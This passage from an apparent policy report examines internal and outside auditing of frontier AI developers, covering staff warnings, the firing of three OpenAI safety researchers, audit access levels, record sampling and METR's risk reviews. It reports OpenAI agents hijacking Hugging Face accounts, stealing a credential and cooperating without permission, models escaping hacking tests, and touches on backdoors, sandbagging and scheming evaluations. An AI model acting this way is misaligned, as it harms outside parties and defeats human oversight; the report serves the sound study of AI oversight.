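| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reviews evidence about a model and its safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leadership | No. This is second-line work. |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety decisions on behalf of the board | No, but an audit team could report to it. |
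| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Mostly upholds the company's AI principles, according to Schuett | No. This is second-line work. |
| Channels for reporting non-compliance | Let staff report possible breaches | No. They supply leads that an auditor could follow up. |

In the 2024 update of his article, Schuett found no public sign that any of the three companies had an internal audit team for its risk management. Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025, found little evidence that anyone was checking the developers' governance or compliance with their frameworks. A company could have an internal audit team without announcing it. For Google DeepMind, an audit team at its parent company, Alphabet, would also count if it covered the Frontier Safety Framework.

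Anthropic has some parts of an in-house audit function. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team tries to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail, and Schuett mentions it as an example of work that internal auditors might do. But the team examines models and methods, not whether executives kept their promises. The yearly review of Anthropic's procedures is closer to a compliance audit, but an outside party does it.

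Anthropic has also given more thought than most developers to how staff report breaches. Under its 2025 policy, they could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, which is a weak safeguard if an employee thinks the officer made the mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation, with more channels for reports and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because staff often see only part of a decision and may not want to make an accusation. But these channels depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to speak, whereas an auditor looks for problems that nobody has reported.

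### When the finding is unwelcome

Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times report, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster".

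The two employees had the kind of knowledge that makes in-house checking attractive, but they took their warning to executives who had a release date to meet. An internal auditor could have taken the same warning to the board, though that might not have been enough either. Five people told The Indian Express that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns over several years, including some with the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about these concerns.

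The models' behaviour also showed warning signs. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several. In September an independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's network as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* notes that OpenAI had already disclosed part of this activity, the theft of a user's credential. OpenAI has accepted that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

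Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in late October OpenAI said it had replayed the July events through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay is an easier test than detecting a breach as it happens, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. But it suggests that the evidence was there to find.

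### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, the researcher who had worried about METR's access, had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. All three had urged the company to make sure people could still read its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Balesni had discussed a proposal on this with a board member and a senior executive.

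The dismissals resulted from a leak investigation. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. OpenAI fired all three researchers about a week after the phone checks.

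Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

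Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

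OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the violations happened more than once and went beyond the work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. OpenAI has referred to "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter leaves out, but has not said what it was.

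Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate a leak about its most valuable technology, and disappearing messages would make any investigator suspicious, though Korbak replies that people in Silicon Valley consider such messages basic security practice. The company may also have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more secrets or breaching the researchers' privacy. But it fired two people who had worked closely with outside investigators, soon after those investigators published an embarrassing report, and it has not publicly explained what the two did wrong. The leak happened in the same weeks as the report, so the timing of the firings doesn't prove what motivated them.

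The dismissals can damage in-house checking even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Other employees see that colleagues who worked with auditors have lost their jobs, and they do not know which rule those colleagues broke. Korbak and Balesni say former colleagues have told them about being afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with the company, but the fear would be reasonable. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

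The researchers sent their letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An independent internal audit team would have been a better place to take the dispute. It could have read the whole investigation file, including the parts too sensitive to publish, and told the board whether the evidence supported the dismissals. The public would still have had to trust the auditors, but OpenAI's staff would have known that someone other than the people who fired their colleagues had reviewed the reasons.

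OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Aschenbrenner claimed that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board, and the commentator thezvi finds this claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

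### What an internal audit needs

An internal audit team should report to directors who do not run the company, and executives should not be able to edit its findings before the directors see them. At OpenAI it could report to the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic to the Trust. The directors should have to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date. Otherwise the board can leave a warning unanswered, as some OpenAI employees believe happened with theirs.

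The board should also set the team's budget, because an executive who can't fire an auditor can still leave her without staff. The budget has to pay for people with rare skills who could earn a great deal building models. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, with an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The team also needs enough time, because if a release date is fixed before the audit begins, the auditors will feel the same pressure as everyone else.

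Protection from dismissal has to cover both the auditors and the people who talk to them. Only the board should be able to remove the chief audit executive. Before firing an employee who has recently given evidence to an internal or external auditor, management could have to explain its reasons to a board committee and give them to the employee in writing. The company could still dismiss someone who had leaked its secrets, but it would have to prove the case to people who were not involved in it.

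The auditors also need the right to see everything, including model designs, raw test logs and staff messages about the results. If a company keeps its most sensitive projects off limits, managers can easily hide problems there. Security is a reason to control how auditors see such material, and Gomez and colleagues describe secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different auditors. The most sensitive documents might be open only to the chief audit executive and one or two technical staff, but someone on the team should be able to read them.

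Finally, employees need lawful ways to speak outside the company, because a board can ignore its auditors. In 2024 OpenAI stopped putting non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, in its standard departure papers and released most former employees from existing ones, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). That helps people who have already left. For current staff, California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. This protection does not cover reports to a non-profit evaluator such as METR.

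Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and requesting answers by 13 November. A promise this broad would be hard for any developer to keep, because safety information can include the design of a model or instructions for getting around its safeguards. The fired researchers asked more narrowly for OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has begun to do this for METR by telling staff to share information except in listed categories such as model architectures.

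Such rules should also name an approved channel that keeps a record of what people say. A record would give the company evidence if someone leaked a secret, and it would protect employees who did not. Neither OpenAI nor Korbak and Balesni can use messages that have disappeared as evidence of whether the pair kept OpenAI's secrets.

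## How would an outside audit work, and how much must the auditor see?

An internal audit team can have a standing right to see every company record, but an outside auditor gets only the access that a contract or law provides. The outside auditor must still reach an opinion that third parties can rely on. Two groups of researchers have worked out in detail how such an audit could be done.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe a check on whether a company follows its own safety framework. They call it a review because "audit" usually implies a more formal procedure and more certainty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want an auditor who also judges the company against laws and industry best practice. They wrote that such audits did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Some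 of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect to carry out these audits. They stand to benefit from the idea, but they also know from experience where access falls short.

### Scope: a company, not a model

The auditor and the company first agree on what the audit will cover. The obvious choice is the newest model, but Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should examine the whole company. Otherwise she can be right about the model and wrong about the danger, which they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways to make one:

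- **Looking at the wrong model.** A developer runs many models at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who clears the flagship may miss a riskier model that only staff use.
- **Missing a change of settings.** The company can keep the same model but loosen a filter or connect a new tool. The test results then no longer describe what people are using.
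- **Testing the parts separately.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps when other software strings its actions together.
- **Checking the wrong defenses.** A company may protect its public service well and store its model weights carelessly. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

To avoid these errors, the auditor examines the models and their surrounding software, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. Records of chip activity can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, she will read a risk report differently if she knows that its writers had a release date to meet.

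An auditor who tries to cover a whole company in three weeks will do it badly. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may focus on one area, as long as the report explains what the audit leaves out.

### The standard: turning promises into checks

Next, the auditor needs something to measure the company against. Homewood and colleagues compare three ways of using a safety framework for this.

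The outside audit that takes the least work is to grade each promise as written. Readers can follow the results easily, but the grading doesn't clarify vague promises, such as OpenAI's about safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

The auditor can instead work from a list of controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures. Suppose a company promises that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough) will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues suggest five controls that the auditor could mark yes or no:

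- Two named people monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback.
- Staff review the possible threats every quarter.
- Staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

This is much easier to check, but five yes answers don't prove that the safety case is accurate, because the staff could hold every meeting and still reach the wrong conclusion. Fixed controls can also make it harder for a company to adapt to a new risk.

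The most demanding method is to grade how well a process works. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds, the lowest grade means it barely forecasts. The third of five grades, often the target, means it follows a fully documented process and uses the forecasts in its decisions. Homewood and colleagues think such grading probably goes beyond a compliance review, since the company only needs to reach the grade that counts as keeping its promise.

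It also matters who decides what the audit tests. Homewood and colleagues would let the company, or a firm it hires, draw up the controls before the review begins. A company could then choose controls it already passes. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and criteria for success, and recommend writing these down before anyone knows the results, so that neither side can change them to get the result it wants. They concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. An auditor who judges adequacy therefore has to rely partly on expert opinion.

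### Evidence, and what a sample can prove

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, indicates whether it has put procedures in place. Operational evidence comes from interviews, meetings and watching people work. Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the models themselves. In general, the auditor learns more from evidence closer to the daily work, and also sees more of the company's secrets.

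An auditor at OpenAI who read only organisation charts and board minutes would have found a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee for safety, but could easily have missed the warning about poor monitoring that two employees emailed to executives. To find it, she would have needed to read the email or interview someone who knew about it.

Employees may not be frank in interviews because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements, or think that speaking up won't change anything. If they own shares in the company, they may also gain from a quick release. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear rules on what staff should share. They also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

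No auditor can read every log and approval, so she takes a sample. Suppose a company has 10,000 records of routine safety checks, and 200 of them, or 2%, show a breach of its rules. If she picks 50 records at random, the chance that all of them are clean is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one breach. With 150 records, her chance rises to about 95%. In general, if a share *p* of the records show a breach and she reads *n* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one is approximately 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

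If an auditor checks 150 of 10,000 records at random and finds no breaches, she can be fairly confident that breaches make up less than 2% of the total, but not that there are none. If only one of the 10,000 records shows a breach, she has a 1.5% chance of picking it. These figures assume that she recognises a breach when she sees one. If 2% of the records show breaches, her chance of finding at least one is 95%, but it falls to 78% if she overlooks half of those she sees.

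Sampling records is a good way to estimate how often staff skip a routine check, but it can easily miss a single disastrous decision. Developers release few major models, so the auditor can read the full file on each release decision and sample only the routine records.

Random sampling also works only if the auditor can draw from all the records. If the company removes the 200 bad ones first, she will find no breaches even if she reads all 9,800 that remain. If it removes 150 of the bad records, her chance of finding a breach in a sample of 150 drops from 95% to about 54%. This can happen without dishonesty, since one team may keep its logs on a separate system that nobody remembered to mention.

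The auditor should therefore pick the sample herself and check the company's list of records against a source that the people who wrote the list don't control. To catch omissions, Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for the company's computing power, and offering protected channels and rewards to employees who report missing information. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it, which is called an adverse inference. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing standards as a precedent and want arbitrators to settle disputes. The rule is effective only if the auditor can publish the refusal. Otherwise the company may prefer an unpublished bad report to handing over the records.

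### Testing: how much of the model must the auditor reach?

The auditor also needs to test the models, or have specialists do so. With black-box access, a tester enters requests and reads the answers, much as a user would. With grey-box access, she can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and may train it further on her own data. With white-box access, she can inspect and change everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

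The argument that testers need more than black-box access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Testers cannot try every possible request, so they may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that further training can bring out abilities a model does not otherwise display. A model's activations may also help reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. But the evidence that white-box methods work comes mostly from models whose weights are public, and Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying them on a closed model.

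*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats black-box access as a minimum, but rates it more highly. Black-box tests work on models of any design, show how the system would actually behave, and carry fewer risks than deeper access.

Black-box tests are better at proving that a danger exists than at ruling it out. A tester who gets a model to produce a working cyberattack has shown the danger without seeing the model's activations. If she fails, the model may be harmless, or she may have asked in the wrong way. Black-box evidence is therefore weakest at supporting the claim developers usually want to make, that a model is safe enough to release.

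Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. They relate these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not fully explain what that means.

| Access Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
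|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query several versions, including ones that rarely refuse; read the chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model on their own data, see word probabilities and see how the filters respond | Also how the developer ran its tests and configured the model | A significant jump in ability |
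| AL3 (white-box) | Also view and change the model's internal workings and examine the filters directly | Also full test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and rules for staff access | A step change in ability, when the release depends on the result |

At AL1 and AL2, evaluators get at least 20 working days, which the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and at AL3 they get more. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually too short to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. During longer testing, though, the company may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators never saw.

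The auditor therefore has to confirm that the company tested and released the same model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving every version an arbitrary number that reveals nothing about its design. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest company could put the same number on two models. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare statistical patterns in the models' output, which would make a swap harder to hide.

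Even AL3 would not be enough to audit the company. For instance, to find out which protections OpenAI was running in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor would have needed deployment records and interviews with the engineers who maintained those protections.

### From draft findings to a published opinion

The auditor then sends the company her draft findings. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors, supply evidence she missed and respond to her preliminary conclusions. For instance, if she has written that nobody approved a release, the company may produce a signed approval from a system she didn't know about.

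The company could also use this stage to pressure the auditor into softening an accurate criticism. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the company's responses kept on record and, where appropriate, included in the final report, so readers can see what it objected to and how the auditor replied. Remaining disagreements would go to arbitration, without delaying the rest of the audit for long.

In the final report, the auditor gives her opinion, her reasons and any reservations. She also states what she examined, what she left out or could not see, how confident she is, and what the company should fix. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach a similar conclusion.

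Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Homewood and colleagues consider a wider range of options, from complete silence to a detailed public report that includes the company's planned fixes. In between, the company could announce only that a review took place, as nuclear power plants sometimes do after confidential reviews by their international industry association.

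Confidentiality may make managers and staff more open with the auditor, and it keeps security weaknesses out of the news. But the public learns almost nothing from an announcement that an audit took place, since a company could make the same announcement after failing. If the audit is meant to give outsiders confidence, they need at least its conclusion and an account of what the auditor could not see.

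The opinion also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine governance once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Each opinion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and would lapse if one of them changed significantly. There is no agreement on how large a change would count as significant. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may behave better than usual when they know a regular review is coming, which is a good reason to add some reviews at other times.

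### How ambitious should an audit be?

For each design question, Homewood and colleagues offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer. Companies can mix them.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
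| What do they look at? | Structural evidence | Structural and procedural evidence, and staff interviews | All four kinds of evidence |
| How do they measure compliance? | Grade the framework as written | Use a short list of controls | Use a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; selected outsiders also get a summary | A summary; selected outsiders also get detailed results |
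| What happens if the company falls short? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
| When does the review take place? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear in every column because they have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets. They lack the knowledge of frontier AI that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have, but those evaluators had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. A joint team would have both kinds of expertise, but each firm might blame the other for a mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose making one lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

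Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance, partly because research on other workplaces found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Reviews would also inform the company's board and could reassure its competitors. Some developers judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so evidence that those rivals are following their safety rules could ease the pressure to hurry. But the company has to pay fees and give up staff time, and a mistaken reviewer could damage its reputation unfairly or create a false sense of security.

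They think leading developers could manage either a minimalist or a more ambitious first review. But the minimalist version has little value except as practice. An accounting firm would compare high-level documents with a vaguely worded framework, and the public would learn only that it had done so. Such a review would probably have missed most of the disputed cases so far, because the crucial evidence in those cases is in test results, deployment records and staff messages. Outsiders would need at least the more ambitious version, with interviews and specific controls, to know whether a company is keeping its promises.

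Brundage and colleagues approach the same choice by asking how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are separate from the Access Levels. An Access Level describes what evaluators receive when they test a model. An AI Assurance Level also covers the company's documents, decisions and staff, and indicates how far readers can trust the auditor's conclusion.

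| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Limited: the auditor found no glaring problems but relied heavily on the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
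| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to important systems, safety cases, decision records, interviews across departments | Several months or more | Moderate: the auditor relied mainly on evidence she checked herself | Problems outside the areas she sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, any record or employee relevant to the audit, continuous monitoring | Several years | High: the conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
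| AAL-4 | Several independent audit teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Very high: the conclusion should hold even if the company tries hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she might report that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for that release. Neither finding would be enough to conclude that the company is safe.

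Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that, with enough investment from companies and funders, AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they describe the last two dates as uncertain. AAL-4 is so demanding partly because they have in mind international agreements under which the United States and China, for example, might each want proof that the other was not cheating.

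At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. That is reasonable if the main danger is sloppiness, much of which an AAL-2 audit could detect. It is a less safe assumption when a company has billions of dollars at stake in a release. An AAL-2 opinion is therefore good evidence about the areas the auditor examined, but weaker evidence that nothing is hidden elsewhere.

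### Would outside auditors make AI less safe?

An auditor who sees more can also leak more. She could expose the model weights, or details of the company's filters that would help someone get around them. Even grey-box access carries some risk, because an evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues note. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods on to another.

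Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers third parties of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors cause harm. Developers also lose secrets when no auditor is involved. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen. It is more useful to compare the extra risk from a few vetted auditors with the weaknesses they might find, including weak security.

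Other industries already manage the risk of showing secrets to outsiders. When one company considers buying another, it can send a "clean team" to study the target's secrets in an isolated workspace, and keep that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly read sensitive documents in a secure room at the developer's office, on a monitored computer that belongs to the developer. The audit team could divide the work so that nobody sees everything, and the developer could log each file the auditors open. Evaluators can also query a model, and use some grey-box and white-box methods, while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

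Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, but they can also silence the auditor, as METR found when it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. An agreement can protect a model's design and the details of its safeguards while letting the auditor publish her conclusion and say which evidence the company withheld.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train the model to answer them without making it any safer. They compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the car ran. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust a promise that nobody is recording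 the questions.

The researchers call this a mutual privacy problem. It arises when the evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to keep secret. For example, the evaluator may want to see the training data to check whether it contains her questions. The developer may want to watch her work to make sure she stays within the agreed limits, but watching her would reveal the questions.

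A neutral intermediary that both sides trust could see everything and pass on only what each side needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would become another possible source of leaks.

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, could do much of the same job without a human intermediary. The model and the test questions would go in, and only the results would come out. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues found that an early demonstration of the idea could run only fixed sets of questions and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

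Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical method that could let a company prove a specific statement about a model without revealing anything else. They currently need too much computing power to be practical at scale. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined also let the developer see the whole audit. Finally, the proofs work only for statements that someone can define precisely in advance, so an auditor could not use one to find out whether a board took a warning seriously.

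For now, developers and auditors have to rely mainly on secure rooms, vetted staff and contracts. These protections are good enough for reading documents and interviewing employees, and Charnock and colleagues think they also make AL2 feasible, with little remaining risk. Full white-box access is harder to justify because a leak could do more damage and the best technical protections are not ready. A developer could reasonably limit such access to its own premises and a handful of people.

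Another objection to outside testing arose in the summer of 2026, when AI models got out of hacking tests that AISI and Irregular were running. More outside testing would give models more chances to escape, and the organisations best at testing for dangerous abilities are not necessarily the best at containing the models.

This is a good argument for strict rules on where and how anyone runs such tests, but a weak one for leaving the tests to developers, since OpenAI was running its own test when its models broke into Hugging Face. The objection also applies to only one part of an audit, because reading minutes and interviewing engineers don't endanger outside companies. An auditor could watch the developer's staff run the most hazardous tests, or examine the full records afterwards and repeat only a few. She would be less independent, because the developer's staff would control what she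 saw. But fewer people would be running dangerous tests, and she could inspect the test environment before anyone switched the model on.

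## What have outside reviews found, and what could they not see?

The outside reviews that developers have allowed so far are narrower than the audits researchers have proposed. METR has done several, as has Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers have found gaps in developers' published reasoning and revised an early account of a serious incident. But developers limited what the reviewers could examine and removed some of the reviewers' evidence before publication.

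### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of the Risk Reports it now issues regularly. The report argued that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by its own staff and one by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR's job was to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion.

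METR did the same in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) drew on public documents, its own measurements of the model and evidence that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic revised the report while METR was working, so METR published one review of the 11 February version and another of a version it received on 3 March, and listed the differences between the two reviews. Readers can see what changed, but the order of events doesn't prove that METR's criticism caused the changes.

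The clearest disagreement came in May. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion, though it did not claim that the risk was high. Anthropic planned to change the report, and METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated the changes but kept the same judgement.

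When Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review. METR reviewed two sections anyway, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. A reviewer should point out when a developer reaches the right conclusion for bad reasons, because the same reasoning may give the wrong answer about the next model.

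### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

METR's most extensive review of Anthropic took 11 weeks and ended on 5 November 2026 with a report. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of its models' progress, and interviews with researchers.

METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This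 is weaker evidence than the scores, and people can work much faster on their own tasks without the company progressing at the same rate.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The internal models rule out that reading. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

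Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report and Anthropic's policy as suggesting that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is one of the conditions that can make an outside review compulsory for Anthropic. METR's estimate is just below 2, with a confidence interval that extends well above and below it, so whether Anthropic has met this condition may depend on how it measures the pace. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

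Readers have METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, but they can't check much of the review or form their own judgement, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. For example, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to progress speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish admitted, "We redacted a lot". He said an account of what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too. This is a good reason, and it would apply to almost any thorough review of AI research.

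### A warning in May

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined several companies together to assess whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. METR tested both public models and models that the participating companies shared. It also used information from the companies and the results of an exercise in which embedded testers attacked safeguards.

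METR organised the evidence by means (what harm agents were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three in February and March 2026. It also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission and attacked another company. METR had not predicted that attack, and OpenAI could not have learned which server to watch from a general warning. But METR had identified the right kind of danger inside the company before any release, and a test of a finished product would probably have missed it. The exercise also had some effect on later reviews. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to METR's questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report.

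### Tests before release

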